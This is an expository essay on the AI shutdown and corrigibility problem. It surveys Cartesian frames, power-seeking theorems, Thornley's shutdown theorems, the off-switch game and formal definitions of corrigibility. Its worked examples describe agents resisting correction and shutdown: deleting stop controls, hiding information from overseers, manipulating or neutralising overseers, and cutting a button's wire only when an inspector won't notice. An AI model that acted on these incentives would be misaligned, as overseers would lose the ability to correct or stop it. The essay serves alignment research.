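Critics of the republican view, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a power to interfere reduces freedom only to the extent that interference is likely. A Cartesian frame can't represent this reply because it has no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a theory of utility to future work, though they allow worlds to be utilities, as in the driver's table. If the agent has a 1% chance of deleting Stop and otherwise leaves everything alone, the principal loses only 0.004 in expected utility, but the utility it can ensure still falls by 4.

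It seems reasonable to leave out columns for unlikely accidents such as meteor strikes, as the critics argue, but to keep columns for anything the agent is able to do, however unlikely it seems. If we included every conceivable accident, no principal could ensure anything, and a good stop button would look no better than a bad one. The critics' argument is weaker for the agent's own behaviour. We may think the agent is unlikely to cut the button's wire because it has behaved well so far, but the principal needs the button most when that impression is wrong.

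### Recovering the order of events

A frame doesn't specify the order of moves, but it can represent a series of them if each row is a complete plan and each world is a complete history. In Garrabrant's example, two people choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Yosef has eight plans, because he can start with either digit and has four rules for choosing the third digit once he sees Zoe's. Zoe has four plans. She can pick 0, pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it.

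Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit in this frame, because none of his plans makes his first digit depend on hers. Garrabrant then moves the choice of the first digit from the rows to the columns, which he calls *externalizing* it. The new frame has four columns, one for each combination of the first two digits, and 16 rows, one for each way the third digit can depend on them. Yosef can observe Zoe's digit in the new frame, so Garrabrant calls her digit observable *after* the first digit.

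Repeating this for later moves produces a series of frames. Garrabrant proved that, from one frame to the next, the party never gains control over a property and never loses the ability to observe one. In the last frame, Yosef can observe the entire number but can't change any of it.

Garrabrant also made a more tentative suggestion that doesn't start from a list of moments. For any two sets of facts, we can ask whether some part of a party could choose the first while observing the second. The more detailed the choice, the less that part may be able to observe while making it. Garrabrant suspects that the limits of this trade-off look a lot like time.

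In this approach, one event comes before another if someone can observe the first while choosing the second. The order may be partial. Suppose the principal decides whether to press the button without knowing whether the agent cuts the wire, and the agent decides whether to cut the wire without knowing whether the principal presses the button. Neither choice can depend on the other, so neither comes first in this order, even if one happens earlier in time.

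However, the method can't represent each choice as coming before the other. If the principal can observe the wire, every column must determine whether the wire is cut, whatever the principal does. If the agent can also observe the button, every row must determine whether the principal presses it, whatever the agent does. But then there is no row in which the principal presses only if the wire is intact, and the principal needs such a row to observe the wire.

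The order of the choices can also be the reverse of their order in time. Suppose the agent can predict perfectly whether the principal will press the button at one o'clock, and decides at noon whether to cut the wire. The agent's choice can depend on the principal's, so the press comes first in this order, although it happens an hour later. The agent can plan to cut the wire only if the principal is going to press the button. Under that plan the system never stops, but an inspector who checks the wire on days when the principal doesn't press the button will find it intact.

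Predictions can also influence each other. The host introduces AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) by describing a chess player whose guess about her opponent's next move affects her own move, which affects the opponent's. Garrabrant's later theory of finite factored sets is meant to model such dependencies without treating belief or agency as basic. Perfect predictors pose a further difficulty for Cartesian frames. A frame lists every world that could result from the principal's choice, but an agent that can prove what the principal will do has ruled out some of those worlds by reasoning alone. Garrabrant called extending the frames to this kind of logical uncertainty a major open problem.

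## When an agent gains by closing off correction, and when it does not

Suppose the agent in the running example cares only about running the plan, so it values Go at 1 and the other two options at 0 in every case. The principal still learns which case holds and chooses the best available option. With all three options available, the principal picks Go only in case 1, so the agent's expected value is 0.6. If the agent deletes only Stop, the principal uses Redirect in cases 2 and 3, and the agent still gets 0.6. Deleting only Redirect doesn't help either, because the principal then uses Stop in those cases. If the agent deletes both, the plan always runs and the agent gets 1. Deleting both options together is therefore worth 0.4 to the agent, while deleting either one alone is worth nothing.

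While Redirect works, the agent has no reason to tamper with Stop alone, but if Redirect broke by accident, deleting Stop would be worth 0.4 to it. An engineer who tested the agent only while Redirect worked could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was safe.

The agent can also get what it wants without touching the stop control. If it only hides which case holds, the uninformed principal picks Redirect and the agent gets 0. But if it also deletes Redirect, the uninformed principal prefers Go, worth 2, to Stop, worth 0, so the plan always runs even though the stop control works perfectly.

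Other goals give the agent no reason to close off correction. An agent that valued the plan only in case 1, when the plan is good, would get 0.6 whether the principal had all three options or only Go. The theorems below address how common harmful goals are, or which features of an agent produce the incentive.

### Turner's theorems on optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al.) studies a single agent in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Each policy produces a *visit distribution*, which records how much time the agent will spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. The agent's options at a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there. One state's options *contain a copy* of another's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option at the second state into an option at the first.

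They also need a definition of "most goals". Take any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most goals, in their sense, if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the reverse. The philosopher David Thorstad restates their two main theorems in a simplified form in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*:

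1. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER (average attainable utility) for most goals.
2. Suppose one action leads to a region whose options contain a copy of those in the region a second action leads to, and no third action leads to either region. Then, for most goals, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second.

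For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in one of three states. It is patient enough that only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the states in the room gets it in the other 18, so entering the room is optimal under three times as many assignments as shutting down. The count works even if we know the agent's reward function exactly, since we can still shuffle its rewards among the states.

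The theorems concern the agent's own options, and an agent can keep its own options open without removing its principal's. Suppose an agent in the running example assigns the values 2, 1 and 0 to Go, Redirect and Stop in some order. If it can only lock in Go, it gains under three of the six possible orders and loses under the other three. If it can take over the principal's choice, it always gets its favourite option, so it gains under all six. Counting goals therefore gives more reason to worry about an agent that could take control of the decision than about one that could only break the controls.

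### What a count of goals can support

Thorstad agrees that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes agents likely to pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI systems would disempower humanity, we'd need to show that they care too little about the harm for it to deter them.

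In the running example, we can calculate how much the agent must care about the principal to leave the alternatives alone. Suppose the agent values Go at 1, as before, but also adds w for each unit of the principal's expected utility. Deleting both alternatives gains it 0.4 and loses it 5.8w, so it leaves them alone if w is above about 0.07. This threshold is low because the agent has little at stake. If Go were worth 100 to the agent, w would have to be above about 6.9. Thorstad calls this kind of failure *rapid swamping*, where an agent cares about people but can achieve so much of some other goal that the harm no longer deters it.

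One of his three objections to the theorems is that they support a different conclusion from the one people draw. Avoiding shutdown would explain why we couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try in the first place. Turner et al. only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Another objection uses an invented environment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways and can never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, so by the second theorem, most goals favour entering it. Either designers can solve the problem by building Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep states are all much the same, in which case counting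 states isn't a good way to predict behaviour.

The second alternative is more plausible, for the same reason that splitting Stop into "lights on" and "lights off" shouldn't make it more valuable. But this alternative doesn't make shutdown more attractive. An agent that doesn't care about sheep would treat all of Dreamland as one useless state and avoid it, just as it would avoid being switched off. Thorstad's example undermines the count, but agents with goals in the outside world might still resist shutdown.

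His last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so what it would do with shuffled goals tells us little about what it will do. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but that doesn't make his honesty a matter of luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffled goals that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. The number of shuffled goals that favour an action is a good guide to behaviour only if training could easily have produced those goals, and the theorems don't model training.

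Thorstad believes that training on vast amounts of human text makes dangerous goals much less likely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused and explained why. This is some evidence that the model understands what people object to, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had real control.

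Some researchers have studied the gap between ideal and trained agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the theorems on optimal policies, and its next chapter extends the theory to learned policies. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) describes a 2023 paper in which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider only goals compatible with an agent's training. They argue that an agent with one of these goals is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out. But they still assume that the agent learns one of the remaining goals, and Clark notes that Turner himself has warned against assuming that trained systems pursue the reward used to train them.

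The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion about agents with randomly chosen desires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more choices later. According to Clark, he finds no bias towards survival, and concludes that we shouldn't think an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Both philosophers conclude that the argument needs more specific assumptions about what artificial agents want.

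### Thornley's three theorems

Elliott Thornley's theorems don't depend on counting goals. In *The shutdown problem*, he derives an agent's behaviour from conditions on its preferences. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These actions change only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

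1. *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would do or get at the next step and uses this to evaluate its present actions.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, if everything else is the same.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between equally good results makes no difference to it.
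5. *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers a press. By the third and fourth conditions, the agent's action doesn't affect how good or bad it is for the agent to be shut down, or to stay on. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each result, and by the sixth condition the agent picks the one that makes its preferred result most likely. In the running example without Redirect, the agent that values only Go faces a 40% chance of a press and would take any action that lowered that chance and had no downside.

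The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have a preference about the button. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds *Completeness*, which requires that for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it likes better than one it also likes better than the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other.

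Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Between runs of the same length, the agent prefers the one with more facts. If it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, which leaves at least 30 pairs where the agent prefers one length to the other. Since pressing the button makes the run short, the agent will usually care whether someone presses it.

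Tampering takes time and resources in practice, and the Third Theorem drops the assumption that it doesn't. The theorem requires Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, along with *Pareto Indifference*, under which two runs are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and end at the same time. It also requires *Patience*, under which the agent would accept some loss now for a large enough gain later and would refuse some gain now if the later loss were large enough. The theorem shows that in any situation where an agent is patient in this sense, it will give up utility at an earlier step to prevent or cause a later press.

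Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, as any reasonably patient agent should. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down right after the first step or after an empty second step. It would then give up 50 facts at the first step to keep the button unpressed and discover 101 at the second. The agent makes this choice if its discount factor is above about 0.495. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts, and with 0.1 only 10.

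Designers therefore face a trade-off between making an agent patient and keeping it easy to shut down. An impatient agent will give up little to avoid shutdown, but it will also neglect any work with delayed benefits. Thornley says the impatient approach could still work if people could ensure that tampering always required a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept.

Thorstad's objection about shuffled goals doesn't apply to these theorems, since each concerns one agent with its actual preferences. His point about competing concerns still applies, because an agent that disliked tampering would violate the third condition of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce this dislike. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, and still use a decoy button or a misleading argument. Its dislike could also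 be too weak to stop it from tampering when the opportunity is unusually good. Designers can use the theorems to identify conditions they might try to break. Thornley's own candidate is Completeness, and a later section discusses the design that follows from breaking it.

### Override as a cost for any settled goal

Clark offers an even more general argument, which is also a reply to Gallow. An agent must keep working on any goal that takes time, so the possibility that someone will stop the agent lowers the goal's expected value. If people intervene with probability v, and an intervention reduces the goal's value by L on average, the expected loss is v × L. For the agent that values only Go, with all the principal's controls working, v is 0.4 and L is 1, so removing the controls is worth 0.4 to the agent. The calculation concerns one goal at a time, so it doesn't depend on how we pick goals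 at random. Clark concedes to Gallow that the argument doesn't determine the size of the loss, so it establishes that agents have an incentive to avoid being stopped but is not a prediction of what they will do.

The argument requires the comparison to hold fixed the resources people supply and the damage an intervention would do. It also requires a goal that does not by its nature depend on people existing and doing well. Most importantly, the agent has to be *settled*, meaning that it expects no intervention to correct a mistake in its goal or in how it pursues that goal. An agent that is sure of its goal but expects its overseers to catch its errors isn't settled, and may value their oversight. Clark admits that under these conditions the claim is nearly true by definition.

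He argues that even an agent that wants people to flourish, and so has no reason to destroy them, may have a reason to stop a few overseers from interfering. Suppose 100 people can override an agent that serves a million, and the agent gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Even if neutralising the overseers reduced their welfare to nothing, total welfare would fall by only 0.01%. A settled agent that expected to raise the total by more than this without their interference would gain by removing their control. It might not have to harm them at all if it could persuade them never to override it.

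This doesn't follow on every view of welfare. If an agent must never deprive anyone of control, the total doesn't matter. If people are also worse off when nobody can hold their rulers to account, capturing the overseers harms the whole million, and the loss is no longer tiny. The agent's possible gain is also limited. If overseers hardly ever intervene, v × L is already close to zero, and the effort of making them intervene less may outweigh the gain.

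### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can have a reason to protect the principal's controls. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such an agent, a robot whose goal is to maximise a human's utility. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the action's utility to the human, and let switching off have utility 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty by having chance pick U at the start and revealing it only to the human.

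Acting immediately is worth the average of U, written E[U], and the robot could get 0 by switching itself off. A human who knows U and chooses well lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0, and the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative, because choosing the better result each time can't be worse on average than committing to one in advance. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the running example without Redirect, U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 2, so Δ is 4.

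The result depends on the robot understanding that the human's decision carries information about U. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, equally likely whether the action is good or bad, waiting would never be better than both acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

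In the full running example, an agent that shares the principal's utility but doesn't know the case would redirect itself if it had to act alone, for an expected value of 2.6. Deferring to an informed principal who always chooses well is worth 7.8. Suppose instead that the principal picks the worst option with probability e, meaning Stop in case 1 and Go in the other two. Those choices average −4, so deferring is worth

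7.8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 7.8 − 11.8e

Deferring is better when e is below about 0.44. This is a generous margin, but it shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that the plan is good. The next table shows the effect of raising the probability of case 1 while keeping case 2 three times as likely as case 3.

| Agent's probability for case 1 | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect principal | Error rate above which the agent acts alone |
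|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9.45 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.945 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that is certain which case it faces gains nothing by deferring, and if the principal ever makes mistakes, it does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise prove that when their robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. So the incentive to defer can disappear as the agent learns, even if nobody changes its goal.

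### Unreliable principals and mistaken agents

It is sometimes better for an agent to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler probably wouldn't use an off switch wisely, so the car shouldn't give the toddler one.

For less extreme cases, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable the human is. With β = 5, the human makes the wrong choice about 45% of the time if U is 1 or −1, but only 12% of the time if it is 10 or −10. This assumption favours deference when the stakes are highest. A principal who panics in an emergency would make more mistakes as the stakes rise, and a robot that relied on this model would defer at the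 wrong times.

A robot that judges its principal unreliable can also work out what the principal wants and do that instead of following the order. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that such a robot can do better than one that obeys an imperfect human literally, but that its performance suffers if its model of the human is wrong. The robot uses the same model to decide whether to obey, so if it misunderstands what the principal cares about, it will see the principal's correct orders as mistakes.

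Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, models a machine and a person who share a reward that only the person knows. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that programming errors in the machine's model of the reward can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

In the running example, suppose the principal makes the worst choice 5% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 7.2. An agent with the right probabilities would defer, since it would tolerate an error rate of up to 44%. But if a programming error made the agent 99% sure of case 1, it would tolerate an error rate of only 1.4%. Out of concern for the principal, it would then run the plan itself, which is really worth 2. An agent that gave cases 2 and 3 zero probability would be worse still, because no order to stop could convince it that it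 was wrong.

Waiting for the principal's answer can also lower the principal's utility. The original game assumes that it does not, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, states that the game's main results depend on this assumption. If waiting lowered utility by more than 5.2 in the running example, acting alone would be better even if the principal never made a mistake.

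### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an agent may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal. In their example, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which only the user knows. The code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

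| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the user agrees. The expected payoff is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which raises the expected payoff to 7/4. Part of the benefit arises because asking now tells the user that the code is modern.

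Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a second version of the example, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If the user can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. The extra information makes a better combination of decisions possible, but only if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

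Enough communication can restore deference. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best plans. In the first version of the example, it would only have to say which type of code it had written. The user could then choose correctly every time, for an expected payoff of 2. But if the assistant can send only a brief status message, it may defer less than if it could send nothing.

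These examples assume that the user benefits whenever the assistant bypasses the off switch. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything the human cares about. A user might reasonably accept a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 to be able to approve every deletion, for example because the assistant could be wrong about the payoffs.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which private information leads to harm. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is about to give way. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is dangerous, so she values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. Asking her to review the proposal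 carries a penalty of 100, and she doesn't treat a request as evidence of danger, so she would still let the robot go ahead. The robot expects this, so it grabs the item without asking, and the stack falls into the aisle.

The operator would step in only if she thought the chance of danger was above about 34%. Below that, she doesn't step in even when the robot knows of a danger and stopping would help. Tong calls the region where this happens a "slab" of avoidable harm. If she knew that the robot asked only when it had found a danger, she would stop it every time it asked, whatever she had believed before. The robot thinks there is a 0.5 probability that this operator minds the danger. Even so, asking whenever the shelf is dangerous would be worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking.

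Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents. With a failing bracket, 90% of attempts end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, which never happens with a sound shelf. She would therefore soon learn of the fault, but only through the harm it caused. The robot could instead ask, even though it expects her to ignore the first request. If she then learns that it asks only when there is danger, she will stop it from the next round on. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking is better than never asking when the robot sees more than about a 13% chance that she minds the danger.

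The robot in this example is not trying to avoid correction, but the operator loses her chance to prevent the accident just as she would if it had disabled the stop control. Tong suggests making requests rare enough to be informative. If a robot asked for approval of every movement, it would never bypass the operator, but she could not tell from its requests which shelf was about to collapse.

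## Defining corrigibility by what the principal can still do

An agent that defers to its principal only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. One response is to define corrigibility by the agent's effect on the principal, whatever its motives. Soares and colleagues' requirements mostly describe the agent's conduct, such as tolerating correction and not deceiving anyone. Four later definitions describe what the principal can still achieve, change or stop after the agent has acted, but they give different results even in simple cases.

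### Non-obstruction

Alexander Turner proposed *non-obstruction* in 2020. An agent is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if switching it on leaves the principal no worse off for any of them:

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S

Here V(P, on) is the average payoff the principal would get with the agent on if the principal's goal were P and it pursued P as competently as it really can. This resembles the dominance order, but it is based on what the principal would actually do, including mistakes, rather than the best it could do in theory.

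In the running example, let the three cases stand for three goals the principal might have. Suppose that without the agent, the principal could do the redirected work by hand or do nothing, so it could achieve Redirect and Stop but not Go.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent off (Redirect, Stop) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent on, leaves Go and Redirect | 10 | 6 | −4 | 7.4 |
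| Agent on, leaves Go and Stop | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent on, leaves all three | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 |

An agent that removes Stop but leaves Go and Redirect raises the average from 3 to 7.4, but it obstructs the principal in case 3, which has a probability of only 0.1. Only the agent that leaves all three options passes. This result depends on S, because the agent that removes Stop would also pass if S left out case 3. S has to be restricted in some way, because every agent obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI system.

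An agent that accepts every correction but works so fast that corrections come too late is corrigible in the literal sense, yet switching it on can still be a disaster. Non-obstruction correctly rules out such an agent when switching it on would leave people worse off. It also permits an agent that nobody could correct, such as one that hid from everyone, replaced the energy it had used and later destroyed itself, because that agent would obstruct nobody. Turner accepts this result because he thinks correction matters only for what it lets people achieve.

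He explains why leaving the choice to the principal is nevertheless the practical way to avoid obstruction. In one example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If she turns it on, it chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs for her. Whatever it chooses, it obstructs some of the goals she might have. If it always brings pancakes, for instance, it obstructs her if she would rather have a dog. Her own behaviour already depends on what she wants, so an agent that lets her choose can serve many goals without knowing which one is hers.

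The definition fails when the outcome would have been bad even without the agent. If a hostile system were about to kill everyone, an agent that killed everyone first would count as non-obstructive. Turner replies that the definition concerns an agent's actual effects, not its intentions. That is consistent, but it means that in a dangerous world, an agent's being non-obstructive can be very little evidence that it is safe.

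One critic raised a subtler problem with the same baseline. Without the agent, people may work very effectively towards a goal that is too narrow, and regret it later. The critic's example is a world remade for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. People would achieve that goal extremely well without the agent, so a non-obstructive agent must not lower their success at it, even if doing so would make nearly every other goal easier to achieve. The agent might even have to take irreversible steps to secure the hairstyles before people changed their minds.

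The rule could also stop an agent from giving useful advice. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan achieves 100 for Q but only 40 for P. The agent knows of a plan that achieves 99 for Q and 90 for P. Most people would want to hear about it, but if telling them would lead them to adopt it, the agent would obstruct Q by reducing what they achieve for it from 100 to 99.

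Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a margin, so that the principal must get, say, at least 98% of what it could get without the agent. The advice would then be allowed. But a percentage of a utility depends on where the zero is set. In case 3 of the running example, removing Stop gives the principal −4 instead of 0, which fails. If we add 300 to every utility, the principal's preferences stay the same, but it now gets 296 instead of 300, or 98.7%, which passes. Stating the margin as a share of the gap between the best and worst outcomes would be better. In case 3, that gap is 10, so a shortfall of 4 is 40% of it and would fail.

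He also replied that non-obstruction is meant to explain why people want corrigible agents, and that he never proposed it as a rule for an agent to follow. This addresses the worry about irreversible steps, since no agent would be trying to satisfy the definition. The problem with advice remains, because anyone who judged agents by the exact definition would still mark down the helpful agent.

The critic also considered comparing the agent with a principal who knows everything the agent knows, so that the agent couldn't satisfy the definition by keeping people ignorant. But real principals know less, so an agent could still satisfy it by creating a situation that only a fully informed principal would handle well.

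### Counting the ways to change an agent

In 2021 Turner proposed a measure of how far a person can change the agent's policy. The measure, *policy-modification corrigibility*, is

C = max over p of I(H; A)

where H is the principal's policy now, A is the agent's policy at a chosen later time, and p is a probability distribution over the policies the principal could think of and carry out. I(H; A) is their *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing H would reveal about A, given the present situation and the agent's present policy.

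Engineers call the same quantity *channel capacity* when they calculate how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the principal is the sender, and the agent's later policy is the message that arrives. If the principal can install any of three policies, the capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With two policies it is 1 bit, and with one it is 0. Unreliable controls lower the capacity. If the principal chooses between two policies and gets the wrong one 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

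An agent that disables the terminal through which people reprogram it scores 0, as it should. So does an agent that manipulates every possible principal into installing the same policy. If the principal is choosing between two new policies and the agent's manipulation blocks the change only 40% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.6 bits. Honest persuasion does not lower the capacity, because the principal can still ignore the argument.

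More bits do not necessarily mean better correction, though. With two policies, an agent that always installs the opposite of what the principal requests still scores 1 bit, because the request completely determines the result. An agent that lets people choose among eight speaking voices but refuses any other change scores 3 bits, nearly twice as many as one that offers Go, Redirect and Stop. The measure also does not account for harm done while making a correction. In Turner's extreme example, an AI kills the person just before making exactly the change she asked for.

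These failures arise because the measure counts distinguishable changes regardless of whether they matter. Turner thinks the measure captures part of the ordinary idea of corrigibility, but says it would be unsafe for a capable agent to maximise it.

### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

Turner makes a related argument about a form of corrigibility in which an agent lets people replace its policy with whichever one they choose, without manipulating them into doing so. Turner argues that an agent can't acquire this form of corrigibility from a fixed utility function over outcomes.

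Suppose an agent can move between three places, A, B and C, for ten steps, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. On its first move it can disable correction. If it doesn't, people give it a new policy that takes it to A. The agent never loses by disabling correction, because it could then go to A itself. Allowing correction is equally good only if A was already its favourite place, so the agent accepts correction only when this doesn't change where it ends up. A is the favourite in a third of the possible rankings of three places, and in 1/n of the rankings of n places.

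People may want to send the agent to B or C instead. To accept every such correction, the agent must value each place at least as much as the other two, so it must value all three equally. It would then have no reason to do anything in particular.

Letting the reward depend on whether people corrected the agent, as well as on where it ends up, doesn't solve the problem. If the bonus for being corrected is large enough, the agent will accept any new policy. But if people are happy with the agent and don't intend to correct it, it will trick them into correcting it when it can, to get the bonus. Without the bonus, it has no reason to trick them, but it again has a reason to disable correction. The agent would have to prefer being corrected when people intend to correct it and not prefer it when they don't, and a single ranking of the same outcomes can't express both preferences.

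The argument depends on what the outcomes include. Designers could deduct reward whenever the agent disables correction, but Turner regards this penalty as a patch because it covers only the methods of disabling correction that they have thought of. The argument sometimes doesn't apply to a reward that depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because such a reward ranks the same outcome differently in different surroundings. The argument also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect which new policy people choose. If the agent can influence that choice, it may have less reason to prevent correction but more reason to steer it.

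### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt consider only one correction, switching the system off. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

1. *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone sets the request H to "shut down", the system and any subagents are certain to shut down.
2. *Vigilance*: if E[U | k] < E[U_{S=0} | k], then H = 0. The principal requests shutdown whenever, given what it knows (k), letting the agent proceed is worse on average than shutdown.
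3. *Caution*: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutdown is no worse on average than a neutral outcome.

Only the second condition is new. It makes the property depend on the principal as well as the agent, so the same agent could have the property with an attentive user but lack it with a careless one.

In their chatbot example, the user may or may not value the conversation. Under one policy, the chatbot leaves her alone and does what she asks. This policy has an expected utility of 1/2 and meets all three conditions. Under another, the chatbot manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she asks. It can still work out from her distorted request whether she values the conversation, so it shuts down when it should. But it isn't shutdown instructable, because it disobeys her.

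Any shutdown instructable agent is *beneficial*, meaning that its expected utility to the principal is at least 0. The proof splits the principal's possible situations into two groups. In the first, shutdown is better on average given what the principal knows, so a vigilant principal asks for it, an obedient agent complies, and the principal gets the utility of shutdown. In the second, proceeding is at least as good on average as shutdown, so the principal does at least as well as under shutdown whichever it chooses. The expected utility over both groups is therefore no lower than that of shutdown, which caution ensures is at least 0.

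This guarantee is modest. In the running example, an agent that deletes Redirect but leaves an informed principal with Go and Stop meets all three conditions. The principal then gets 6, which is above 0 but 1.8 less than with Redirect available.

The guarantee also permits some secrecy, because vigilance in Carey and Everitt's formula depends on what the principal knows. They say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. But if the agent deletes Redirect and hides which case holds, the uninformed principal prefers Go to Stop. The principal still counts as vigilant when it lets the plan run, although it gets 2 instead of 6. The condition does rule out deception that makes the principal proceed when stopping would be better on average. For example, if case 1 had a probability of 0.4, proceeding would be worth −2, and a principal that trusted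 the agent and let the plan run would not be vigilant.

Constant supervision isn't always possible, so Carey and Everitt define an alternative called *shutdown alignment*. An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever shutdown is better given what the principal knows, whether or not the principal asks. A cautious, shutdown aligned agent is also beneficial, by almost the same proof. Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but the manipulative chatbot is shutdown aligned without being shutdown instructable.

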